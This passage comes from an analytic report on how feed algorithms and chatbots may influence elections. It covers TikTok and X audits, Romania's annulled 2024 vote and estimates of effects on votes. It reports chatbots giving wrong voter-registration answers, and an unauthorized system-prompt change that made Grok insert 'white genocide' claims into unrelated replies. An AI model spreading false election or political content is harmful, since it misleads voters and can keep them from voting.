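One is the supply of content. If 60 of every 100 political videos favour Republicans, a feed that picks videos at random will also favour Republicans. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the TikTok paper, reports 75 Republican-aligned channels and 56 Democratic ones. But the researchers found these channels largely through TikTok's recommendations, so the count cannot show what was available before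 ranking.

Audience demand can have the same effect. Biswas, Sabet and Lin (2025) analysed 51,680 political videos in *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* and found that toxic and partisan ones attracted more engagement. If people watch attacks on Democrats for longer, software that ranks videos by predicted viewing time will promote those attacks without any political aim. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with 48 models that recommended videos according to public measures such as likes, comments and follower counts. None produced as large a skew as TikTok did. They also calculated that a hidden measure of engagement could explain the skew only if the gap between the parties on that measure were 98 times the gap in likes. Popularity alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but outsiders cannot see how long people watch each video, and likes may be a poor guide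 to that.

Eight of the 12 Democratic channels used to train the TikTok accounts belonged to officeholders, while the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators, so TikTok may have responded to that difference as well as to party. The test accounts also watched every video TikTok showed them, whereas a real Democrat might quickly swipe past an attack on her party or stop to argue with it.

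Ziv Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that posts from accounts people followed on X tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30). Posts the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with users' values, more so for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that did not. X gives replies a high weight, so its algorithm may show Democrats more conservative posts partly because they argue with them. The evidence for this is thin, because only 149 participants provided usable records of engagement.

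Finally, a company can deliberately rank certain content higher or lower, as Facebook did with its emergency measures in 2020. An audit of one period can rarely separate this from the other causes. A sudden change across all test accounts, with no matching change in what people posted or watched, would be stronger evidence of a deliberate change, and internal records would be stronger still. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that TikTok favoured Republicans on purpose.

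### How accurate chatbots are about voting

Questions about voting procedures have correct answers, so an auditor does not need to decide what a neutral answer would be. In early 2024, the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between journalists and researchers, asked five chatbots about voter registration in Nevada. As Fortune (2024) reported, four wrongly said that voters could not register in the last weeks before the election, although the state had allowed registration on election day since 2019.

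Such mistakes could now reach more people. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of US adults said they used chatbots, up from a third in 2024. About four in ten said they used them to search for information.

Even a modest error rate matters for someone who asks several questions. If one answer in ten is wrong and errors are independent, a voter who asks three questions, about her registration, polling place and identity documents, has a 27% chance of getting at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.9³).

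Chatbots also make many mistakes on broader political questions. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Forum AI also reported that 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% figure is harder to interpret because an answer with no factual errors could fail for citing a source the evaluators considered poor.

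These rates should be compared with those of voters' other sources, which are also imperfect. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher would be delighted if three quarters of a class got such questions right with a search engine. But answers found through a search are easier to check. In the Shorenstein Center's browsing data, people were far more likely to visit a government page soon after a voting-related search than after seeing voting information in a chatbot.

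### Chatbots as voting advisers

Some people ask chatbots whom to vote for. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a voter who no longer had time to research candidates, so he used a chatbot and then recommended the method on TikTok. Experts in the article warned that confident answers may discourage people from checking the facts.

Before the 2026 election to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, BBC journalists asked popular chatbots how BBC Wales's "undercover voters" should vote. Summer reports in *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election* that several gave inaccurate or confusing details. This is evidence of factual errors in the advice, but it does not establish whether the chatbots favoured a party. To test for favouritism, researchers could give a chatbot each party's positions as if they were a voter's opinions and count how often it recommended the matching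 party.

Even that test could miss differences between users. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes MIT research on how chatbots answer different voters. The researchers said it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. If a chatbot adapts its answers to the information it has about a user, an auditor with a blank account will not see the answers that user gets.

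### Exposure and changed minds

None of these audits measured votes. A difference in exposure may also be smaller than it sounds. If a Democrat watches 200 TikTok videos a day and 20 are political, a gap of 7.5 percentage points amounts to one or two extra videos a day from the other side.

Even the direction of an effect on voters is uncertain. Attacks on Democrats might persuade a Democratic viewer, discourage her from voting or make her angry enough to volunteer for their campaign. In the 2023 experiment on X, the users whose feeds gained the most conservative content were not the ones whose opinions seem to have changed.

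Milli and colleagues came closer to measuring influence by asking people how each tweet made them feel about their political opponents, but this captured only immediate reactions. Guess and colleagues moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months and found no significant change in affective polarization.

Ibrahim and colleagues note that young voters moved 10 points towards Trump between 2020 and 2024, and that many of them get their news from TikTok. The audit cannot show whether the skew in the feed contributed to this shift, because it has no data on how any TikTok user voted, and prices, the candidates and other media also changed in those years.

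Wrong answers about voting could affect an election without changing anyone's opinion, because a voter who believes she has missed the registration deadline may stay at home. To estimate how many people this keeps from voting, researchers would need to know how many people asked, believed the answer and did not check it elsewhere.

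## Elections and incidents in which machine influence was alleged

Most public disputes about algorithms and elections are about whether a system changed the result, but audits only measure what people see. The most serious dispute was in Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election in 2024, partly because of a campaign on TikTok. Others involve the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, Russian accounts on Twitter, and Elon Musk's control of X and the chatbot Grok. Investigators documented misconduct in several of these cases, but nobody has shown that it changed a result. The same evidence is missing for Robert Epstein's claims about Google.

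### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica worked for Donald Trump's campaign in 2016. It had obtained Facebook data from an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, whose personality quiz collected information about the people who installed it and their friends. Roughly 300,000 people installed it, and Facebook estimated that the data covered up to 87 million. In 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, fined Facebook £500,000 for failing to protect its users.

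Cambridge Analytica was said to be able to work out a voter's personality from her Facebook likes, then change her vote with an advertisement designed for that personality. The firm encouraged this belief and advertised that it had 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million Americans. In a letter to a parliamentary committee in October 2020, the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, wrote that the firm may have exaggerated how much data it had. Her investigators found that it mostly used standard methods and widely available technology. Its predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the data used to build its models, and some of its staff doubted them in internal messages.

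Research on personality targeting gives the claim limited support. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues advertised cosmetics to women whose Facebook likes suggested that they were extraverted or introverted. Advertisements that matched a woman's personality led to about 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. But the campaign reached about 3.1 million people and sold only 390 products, so the increase meant few extra sales. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson replied in 2018 that Facebook's software had chosen which women saw each advertisement, so the groups were not random and the women who saw matching advertisements may have been more likely to buy anyway.

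Voters are harder to influence than shoppers choosing between similar products. In the British chatbot experiments, personalizing the arguments made little difference. Cambridge Analytica's misuse of data is well established, but there is no good evidence that its personality models decided the 2016 election.

### The Internet Research Agency on Twitter

The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, ran thousands of Twitter accounts before the 2016 election, many of them posing as ordinary Americans. US prosecutors charged it with conspiracy in 2018. In *Cyberwar* (2018), the communication scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson argued that Russian trolls and hackers had probably helped Trump enough to make him president.

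Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) tested the Twitter part of this claim in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*. They surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users several times during the campaign and identified which of the agency's posts could have appeared in their timelines. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure. Strong Republicans had about nine times as much exposure as Democrats and independents, so the posts mostly reached people who already supported Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's timeline contained about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

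Changes in attitudes, polarization and voting did not differ meaningfully between people with more exposure and people with less. This is fairly strong evidence against a large effect. It can't rule out a small but decisive one, because Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by about 78,000 votes in total, and a survey of 1,500 people can't detect a change that small. The study also did not cover the agency's posts on Facebook and Instagram, or the emails that Russian military intelligence stole from Democrats and released.

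### Romania's annulled presidential election

Călin Georgescu, a nationalist with little coverage in the mainstream media, came first in Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.94% of the vote. At the start of the month, polls had put him below 1%. The table combines the chronologies in *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024), an analysis by the legal scholar Bianca Selejan-Guțan in Verfassungsblog, and the *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) by the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law. It also includes later events.

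| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2024 | Georgescu comes first and Elena Lasconi, of the centre-right, second |
| 28 November | After complaints from two other candidates, the Constitutional Court orders a recount |
| 2 December | The court confirms the result |
| 4 December | President Klaus Iohannis declassifies intelligence notes about Georgescu's campaign |
| 6 December | The court annuls the whole election, two days before the runoff |
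| 17 December | The European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok |
| 6 March 2025 | The European Court of Human Rights declares Georgescu's application inadmissible |
| 18 May 2025 | Nicușor Dan wins the new election, from which the authorities had barred Georgescu |

### What the intelligence notes contain

The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) describes a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Organizers on Telegram told volunteers which hashtags and emoji would exploit TikTok's algorithm, and how to alter copied videos so the platform would treat them as original. A South African company offered influencers €1,000 to share a video. A Romanian programmer, Bogdan Peșchir, gave more than a million euros to TikTok users. Georgescu had declared he spent nothing on his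 campaign.

The same note contains much smaller figures that TikTok had given the authorities. TikTok found 1,183 accounts that put the tag #CG11 on all their videos. It identified only 76 of these as created purely to promote Georgescu and linked the rest to real people who supported him voluntarily. Another 83 accounts posted comments with a distinctive string of emoji. TikTok also confirmed that, in the month before the vote, Peșchir had paid $381,000 to users promoting Georgescu. The main Telegram channel had 1,088 subscribers on election day and 5,005 a week later, so most joined too late to affect the first round.

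Some of the intelligence service's reasoning is weak. It found that each account in the network had its own internet address and interpreted this as a deliberate method. But thousands of unconnected supporters would also have separate addresses, so this evidence does not distinguish a hidden network from genuine supporters.

TikTok later told officials in Bucharest and Brussels that it had neither found nor been shown any evidence of the 25,000-account network. bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference* quotes this statement from the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a staff report that accuses the European Commission of censorship. TikTok had an interest in denying that it had missed such a network, and the committee had a political interest in publicizing the denial. TikTok did report removing six covert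 influence networks in 2024 that had targeted people in Romania, according to Agerpres' *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (2026).

The evidence about who was responsible is also incomplete. Euronews (2024) reported that the declassified notes attributed the campaign to a probable "state actor", which many people took to mean Russia. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) noted that the intelligence agencies had not provided concrete evidence. In December 2024 the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, one of Georgescu's mainstream opponents, had originally paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping him. The intelligence service had listed that campaign's hashtag as indirect promotion of Georgescu. Some activity that looked like part of one coordinated operation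 may therefore have had separate sponsors with different aims.

### Whether the campaign won him votes

According to the intelligence service, the TikTok campaign for Georgescu "managed to ensure his victory in the first round". Its evidence is mainly about timing. Georgescu's support in the polls rose to 6.2% in mid-November and 10.6% just before the vote, while activity on TikTok was increasing. The videos may have won him support, but a candidate gaining support for other reasons would also attract more videos. The last polls still understated his support by about 12 points, so earlier polls may have missed supporters he already had in early November.

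In the official results, Georgescu received about 2.12 million votes, roughly 350,000 more than Marcel Ciolacu, the Social Democrat who came third. To put him in the runoff, TikTok would have had to win him at least 350,000 voters, or about one in six of his total, assuming they would otherwise have stayed at home. An effect that large is more plausible for Georgescu than for most candidates because he had been almost unknown, and people had to hear of him before they could vote for him. In Epstein's search experiments, too, rankings had more influence on people who knew little about the candidates.

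The TikTok campaign could have changed who faced Georgescu in the runoff even if he would have come first without it. This would have required a much smaller effect, because Lasconi beat Ciolacu for second place by only about 2,700 votes. If the campaign took 3,000 more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi, it decided who came second.

The May 2025 rerun of Romania's annulled presidential election gives some indirect evidence that Călin Georgescu's support did not depend on one campaign. George Simion, another nationalist, won 41% in the first round. But anger about the annulment may have increased Simion's vote, so his result is a poor guide to what would have happened in 2024 without TikTok.

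### The court's reasoning and its critics

*Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) summarizes the Constitutional Court's reasons for the annulment. The judges held that Georgescu's campaign had misused social media algorithms, that his posts lacked the labels required for electoral advertising, and that platforms had given him preferential treatment. They also found that his declaration that he had spent nothing contradicted the intelligence notes. In their view, this misled voters and deprived other candidates of an equal chance. The court did not estimate how many votes any of this had changed.

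Four days earlier, the same court had confirmed the result. Selejan-Guțan explains that the court had relied only on the recount and had not asked for the classified intelligence, although the defence council had already met to discuss it. The law on presidential elections allows annulment when fraud affects which candidates reach the runoff. In its second decision, the court relied instead on its general constitutional power to ensure that presidential elections follow the correct procedure. It acted on its own initiative and did not examine the complaints people filed after the notes became public.

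The annulment also angered Georgescu's opponents. Lasconi, who might have won the runoff, accused the court of "trampling on democracy", according to OSW's *Romania constitutional court annuls presidential election* (2024). But Ciolacu called the annulment the only correct solution after the declassification.

The Venice Commission set out standards that help to assess the Romanian decision, though it did not judge the decision itself. A court can annul an election if serious irregularities may have affected the outcome. Requiring proof that they did would be too strict, because nobody can count the votes changed by an unfair campaign as they can count lost ballots. But the threshold should be high, and the Commission lists Romania among the countries that appear to require an effect to be more likely than not. A court that acts on its own initiative must explain why it is convinced, and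 should give the affected candidates a chance to present their evidence. It must not base its decision solely on classified intelligence, because the public cannot check that intelligence.

Under these standards, the undeclared funding is the strongest ground for the annulment. A court can compare payments with a candidate's declaration without knowing how TikTok's algorithm works. The Venice Commission stressed that success on social media is not in itself a violation, and that it is hard to see how the content of a candidate's messages could justify annulling an election. The ruling is weaker on the link to the result. The intelligence notes, public by then, mostly contained the agencies' conclusions and little of the underlying evidence, and the court did not explain how likely the violations were to have changed the ranking of the candidates.

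In the court's defence, the runoff was two days away and people had already started voting. A careful study of the campaign would have taken months, and by then Romania might have had a president who owed his office to illegal funding. This is a good reason to have a power to act quickly, but the court was still obliged to explain its reasons.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled Georgescu's appeal inadmissible without deciding whether the election or its annulment was fair. According to its *Inadmissiblity decision concerning Romania* (2025), the right to free elections in the European Convention covers the legislature, not the Romanian presidency.

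### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission is investigating whether TikTok broke the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections. According to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), the investigation covers how TikTok protected its recommendations against coordinated or automated manipulation and how it handled political advertising and paid political content. TikTok could be at fault even if the campaign changed no votes, because the law is about how it managed the risk.

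The result of the Commission's investigation was still awaited in November 2026, according to Veridica's *Breaking Fake News*. In September, Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs a European Parliament committee on protecting democracy, had urged the Commission to publish its results, as reported in Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026). In October, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Romanian journalists that officials were still requesting large amounts of evidence from TikTok and were also using evidence from later elections. He also said the company risks a fine of up to 6% of its global turnover, according to Agerpres.

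The Commission announced a preliminary finding against TikTok's "For You" feed on 6 November 2026, but it concerned the feed's possible harm to mental health, not elections.

### Elon Musk's account on X

*A Computational Analysis of Potential Algorithmic Bias on Platform X* (Graham and Andrejevic, 2024) examined whether X had begun to promote posts by its owner, Elon Musk, more than before. It compared his account with those of other prominent political commentators and found a sudden change around 13 July 2024, the day he endorsed Trump. Afterwards, his posts averaged 138% more views and 238% more reposts than before, while the other accounts gained less.

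That was also the day a gunman tried to kill Trump, so interest in politics rose sharply, and Musk's endorsement was also news. The figures fit this explanation fairly well. If views rose to 2.38 times their earlier level and reposts to 3.38 times, reposts per view rose by about 42%. Showing the same kind of post to more people would not normally make each viewer more likely to repost it. Musk's posts may have become more popular, and a ranking system based on engagement would then have shown them to more people without any special instruction. But X could also have changed its algorithm at the same time, and view counts alone cannot rule that out.

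The evidence of intervention is better in an earlier case because it comes from people who knew about the change and does not have to be inferred from a rise in popularity. In February 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported, based on interviews with employees, that Musk had complained when a post by Joe Biden got more views than his own, and that engineers then changed the system to multiply the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. Neither case includes evidence that the extra attention changed anyone's vote.

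### Grok and "white genocide"

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot developed by Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. Velez and colleagues give baseball and sinus treatments as examples. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation, and that the change broke the company's internal rules. xAI did not name the person responsible, but it began to publish Grok's prompts. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had made similar claims about the country.

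Commentators feared that a chatbot's owner could use it to influence the beliefs of millions of people. The episode is strong evidence that someone with access can change a chatbot's answers very quickly, and that xAI's internal checks failed to prevent it. But nobody measured whether it changed users' opinions, and the claims were so out of place that people noticed them almost immediately. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot could influence people less obviously by emphasizing some sources or arguments over others. But their own test of covert persuasion found only a very small effect.

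### Gaming, intervention and ordinary operation

People often describe all these cases as "the algorithm" favouring someone, but a post can gain attention in at least three ways.

| Mechanism | Example | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders game the ranking | Telegram organizers tell volunteers which hashtags and emoji to use | Instructions, payments, accounts created for the purpose |
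| Owners change the system | Engineers multiply the scores of Musk's posts | Code, internal records, testimony from staff |
| The system operates as usual | A feed shows more of whatever a user already watches | A comparison with a chronological or random feed |

The Romanian case may involve more than one of these. Volunteers on Telegram tried to manipulate TikTok's ranking. The intelligence service also reported that TikTok had classified posts promoting Georgescu as entertainment, so its limits on political content did not apply to them, while it filtered many of his rivals' posts. This may be what the court meant by preferential treatment. It could have happened without anyone at TikTok supporting Georgescu, because software that misclassifies a political video as entertainment will promote it whenever people keep watching.

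Some of the money bought influence without deceiving the algorithm. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) distinguishes fake engagement from undisclosed payments to influencers and gifts to people who livestreamed political content. An influencer's followers may watch a paid endorsement because they like her, and the ranking system correctly records their interest. Disclosing the payments might solve that problem, but better detection of fake accounts would not. Neither remedy would help if a platform's owner changed the ranking. Outsiders would then need access to the code and the records of who changed it.

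### Why one election rarely gives an estimate

To calculate how many votes the TikTok campaign won for Georgescu, researchers would need to know how the election would have gone without it. They can't rerun the election, and comparing voters who saw his videos with voters who did not would be misleading. Suppose 40% of those who saw the videos voted for him and 15% of the others did. The whole 25-point difference could exist without any persuasion, because TikTok shows videos to people who are likely to enjoy them.

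Polls before and after a campaign cannot isolate the effect of online content either. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, which is larger than many winning margins, and other events during the campaign could also have changed the result. Researchers can measure the effect better when a platform randomly selects who sees the content, as when Twitter kept a random 1% of its users on a chronological feed. TikTok would have needed a similar group in Romania before the campaign began, and a way to learn how those users voted.

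Individual cases can still establish that someone broke the law, that a platform's defences failed or that one employee can change what a chatbot tells everyone. Sometimes they can also show that a large effect is unlikely, as the survey of Twitter users did for the Russian posts. In Romania, TikTok's internal records could show how many views came from coordinated accounts and how its software treated each candidate's posts. If the Commission published that evidence, outsiders could judge how far the campaign had distorted what voters saw, but not how many votes it changed.

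## Estimates of the effect on whole electorates

Researchers can estimate a platform's effect on votes by comparing thousands of places that voted in the same election. If a platform spread further in some counties than in others for reasons unrelated to politics, differences in how those counties voted may reveal its effect. One such comparison suggests that Twitter lowered Donald Trump's vote share in 2016 and 2020. However, experiments on campaign contact and advertising have found very small effects or none in American general elections.

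Comparing candidates who use a platform with those who do not would be misleading, because energetic candidates probably post more and also knock on more doors. *Does Campaigning on Social Media Make a Difference?* (2017) found that in the British elections of 2015 and 2017, candidates with a Twitter account had vote shares about 1 to 2 percentage points higher than those without, and sending ten times as many tweets was associated with about 1 extra point. When the researchers looked only at changes between the two elections, which removes any differences between candidates that stayed constant, the estimate for ten times as many tweets fell to just over half a point. Even that could partly reflect candidates who campaigned harder in every way the second time.

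### Twitter's early spread and US elections

Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*, based a better comparison on South by Southwest, a festival held every March in Austin, Texas. Twitter was a year old and little known when it put screens in the festival's hallways in 2007 and let visitors sign up by text message. Twitter's monthly growth rate quadrupled. A social network is more useful when people nearby also use it, so the places where these early users lived still had more users years later.

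For each of 3,065 counties, the researchers counted the people who followed the festival's Twitter account and had joined Twitter in March 2007. Counties with many such people might be unusual, for example because they have more technology workers, so the researchers also counted followers who had joined in 2006. Both counts indicate local interest in the festival, but only the March 2007 count predicted how many people used Twitter later.

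The estimate comes from two results. Counties with 10% more of the March 2007 followers had 5.2% more Twitter users in 2014 and 2015, and gave Trump about 0.11 percentage points less of the two-party vote in 2016. If the festival affected votes only through Twitter, dividing one by the other gives the effect of 10% more Twitter users:

0.11 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 0.21 percentage points

The 95% range is roughly 0.05 to 0.37. The estimate for 2020 is almost the same, at 0.20.

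This is a larger effect on each user than it seems, because only about a quarter of American adults used Twitter. To account for that, Fujiwara and colleagues calculate a persuasion rate:

f = θt / (e(1 − y)) = (0.021 × 0.55) / (0.25 × 0.54) ≈ 8.6%

Here θ is the effect of Twitter use on Trump's vote share, t is turnout, e is the share of adults on Twitter and y is Trump's vote share. The result means that about one in twelve Twitter users who voted for Hillary Clinton would not have done so without the platform. The true rate per user is lower if users also passed what they read on to other people. Other researchers have estimated rates of 27% to 58% for Fox News.

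The calculation assumes that the festival affected votes only through Twitter use. Several checks support this assumption. The March 2007 count had no significant link with presidential results from 1924 to 2012, or with House and Senate results in any year. Follower counts for five other festivals, including one in Austin, did not predict Twitter use or votes. In survey data, the effect came mainly from independents, who have weaker party loyalties. Tweets about Trump were also 70% more likely to lean Democratic than Republican, which makes the direction of the effect plausible.

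The estimate shrinks from 0.72 points to 0.21 as the researchers adjust for more differences between counties, so differences they could not measure might reduce it further. By one method, the unmeasured differences would have to matter seven times as much as the measured ones to eliminate the effect, but by another only 1.7 times as much. Places that send people to a technology festival might also have disliked Trump in particular, and no election before 2016 would have revealed that. The count of earlier followers is a fairly weak check on this, since only 20 counties had followers from 2006 but none from March 2007.

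*Do Social Media matter?* (Rotesi, 2017) used another natural experiment, in which sports teams signed players with Twitter accounts, giving local fans a reason to join. Fujiwara and colleagues report that a 2019 version found the opposite effect, with Twitter reducing the Democratic vote share across the presidential elections of 2008 to 2016. They object that it combines those elections into one estimate, so readers cannot check whether the places being compared already differed before Twitter mattered.

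Neither study isolates the effect of the algorithm. Twitter only introduced algorithmic ranking in 2016, and the researchers measured the effect of having more people on the platform, including the effect of everything they read there. Fujiwara and colleagues suggest that Trump's own tweets may have put off moderate voters, which could also have happened on a chronological feed.

### Mobile internet and trust in government

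The same approach works for technologies that arrive in different regions at different times. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, studied the first mobile networks fast enough to browse freely and watch videos on a phone. They combined coverage maps with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017, and compared changes in regions that gained coverage sooner with those in regions that gained it later.

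In an average region, 39% of the population gained access to 3G over the decade. This lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. To check that 3G caused the change, the researchers used data on lightning, which damages equipment and slows the spread of mobile networks. Regions with more lightning got 3G later for reasons unrelated to politics, and comparing them with other regions confirmed the result. Confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet, did not change.

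The effect on votes in Europe was larger. Across 102 parliamentary elections in 33 countries, the average decade of 3G expansion reduced governing parties' share of the vote by 4.7 percentage points. It raised the share of right-wing populists by 4.6 points and that of left-wing populists by 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing.

Much of this may have happened because voters learned the truth. Confidence in government fell only where governments did not censor the internet, and it rose in the few countries with the least corruption. Real corruption scandals also changed people's perceptions of corruption more in regions with 3G. But better information does not explain why only populists benefited, and Guriev and colleagues leave that question open. Mobile internet also includes messaging and ordinary news sites, so these figures are even weaker evidence about ranking than the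 Twitter study. They suggest, however, that a change in how people get information can move several percent of the vote over a decade.

### The case that most political messages change few votes

By contrast, *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) gives a best estimate of zero for the effect of campaign contact and advertising on which candidate Americans choose in a general election. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments on letters, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, then ran nine new ones on door-to-door canvassing.

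Their explanation is that by election day most voters have already heard all they care to remember about the candidates, and they get most of the information they need from the party label. Contact many months before the election often changed people's preferences when researchers surveyed them soon afterward, but the change faded before the election. The same methods used close to election day usually had no effect, even in surveys taken soon after contact.

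If campaigns persuaded people but the two sides cancelled out, as a common objection holds, these experiments would not show an effect of zero. The researchers chose at random who was contacted, and the opposing campaign could not aim its reply at only those people.

Kalla and Broockman found exceptions. Campaigns changed votes in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them. They could also change votes in a general election when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and opponents worked hard to find voters who might switch. One canvassing organization ran early experiments to identify such voters. In one state, this approach gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than conventional targeting, according to Kalla and Broockman's summary.

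Evidence about online advertising was more limited, and a pollster had complained that experiments with a single advertisement were like testing the effect of one potato chip on a person's health. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) addressed that complaint by testing a whole advertising campaign. Acronym, a left-leaning organization, spent $8.9 million on social media advertisements against Trump and for Joe Biden over the eight months before the 2020 election. It aimed them at voters in five closely contested states who had no strong preference and followed politics little. The average person in the treatment group received 754 advertisements, while a randomly chosen control group received none of them.

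The campaign had no detectable effect on overall turnout, with an estimated change of −0.06 percentage points and a range of −0.30 to 0.17. It may have raised turnout by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, but the difference between these effects only just reached statistical significance. The researchers could not see whom people voted for, so they may have missed some people who were persuaded to change their vote.

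Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, instead removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the same election. Among 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, they detected no effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates or polarization. Most of the presidential advertisements targeted the party's own supporters, and the most common kind was an appeal for donations.

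Sceptics can argue from these results that if hundreds of advertisements designed to change votes barely do so, a feed designed to keep people scrolling should do less, especially since most of its content is not political. They can also point out that Trump's strongest support in 2016 came from older, rural voters without a college degree, who were among the least active on social media. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, followed two large groups of Americans and recorded their online activity during the 2020 election and the pandemic. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in their ability to tell true claims from false ones.

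This argument is strong for general elections between well-known parties but weaker for primaries and ballot measures, where Kalla and Broockman themselves found that persuasion works. It may be compatible with the Twitter result, because Trump was an unusual candidate, the effect came from independents, and he lost votes while other Republicans on the same ballot did not. An advertisement is also easier to recognize and dismiss than a friend's post, and eight months of advertisements cannot reproduce the effect of years on a platform.

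### How many voters the systems reach

The effect on an election depends on how many voters a system reaches as well as how strongly it influences them. In the autumn of 2026, estimates of reach varied widely with what researchers asked or measured:

| Source | Measure | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Shorenstein Center | Saw voting information on social media | 47% |
| AP-NORC | Had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 21% |
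| Pew | Used AI chatbots for election information | 8% |
| Shorenstein Center | Searched for voting information | 8% |
| Shorenstein Center | Saw voting information in an AI tool | 5% |

The AP-NORC figure comes from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October. It probably overestimates actual use, because some people who plan to consult a chatbot never do. The Shorenstein Center's figure of 5% is probably too low. It covers only desktop browsing and counts AI summaries on search pages as search. It also covers only information about how and where to vote, so it misses conversations about candidates. Three quarters of the participants visited an AI service at some point, so the potential reach is much greater than any of these figures for chatbots.

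Even people who see such information see little of it. On average, only 2% of the pages that the Shorenstein Center's participants visited contained terms about voting. People seek out election results more actively. *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (Matsa, 2026) reports that 90% of adults had heard about the results and that most had looked for them. Younger and older adults used very different sources, so a change to one platform would probably reach one generation more than another.

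### From a small shift to a winning margin

Suppose a chatbot reaches 21% of voters and raises support for one of two candidates by 1 percentage point among them. In an electorate of a million, it reaches 210,000 people and 2,100 of them switch. One candidate loses 2,100 votes and the other gains them, so the margin changes by 4,200 votes, or 0.42 percentage points. If those 2,100 people stayed home instead of switching, the margin would change by about half as much.

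Trump won Michigan by 0.2 points in 2016, and Biden won Georgia by 0.2 and Arizona by 0.3 in 2020. A shift of 0.42 points against the winner in every state would have reversed all three results, but Trump would still have become president in 2016 and Biden in 2020. In 2024 it would not have changed the presidential result in any state. It would have changed the 2000 election, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes in Florida. A shift of that size could change more results in smaller contests. In the British elections covered by *Does Campaigning on Social Media Make a Difference?*, about 4% of local races were decided by less than 1 point.

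Fujiwara and colleagues calculate that 30% more Twitter users would have lowered Trump's vote share by 0.63 points. That would have changed the margin between him and Clinton by twice as much, 1.26 points. He won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than 1 point each, and Clinton would have become president if she had won all three.

The figure of 0.42 assumes that the effect lasts until election day and that all the influence favours one side. A fuller formula is

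M = 2 × r × s × k × n

where r is the share of voters reached, s is the initial shift among them in percentage points, and k is the fraction of the shift that remains on election day. The last term, n, is the share of those reached whom the system pushes towards one candidate, minus the share it pushes towards the other. If 60% get a push one way and 40% get an equal push the other way, n is 0.2.

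| Scenario | r | s | k | n | Change in margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 21% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Reach of social media | 47% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Lower estimate of chatbot use | 8% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Two thirds of the effect fades | 21% | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Influence split 60 to 40 | 21% | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Low use, fading and split influence | 8% | 1 | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
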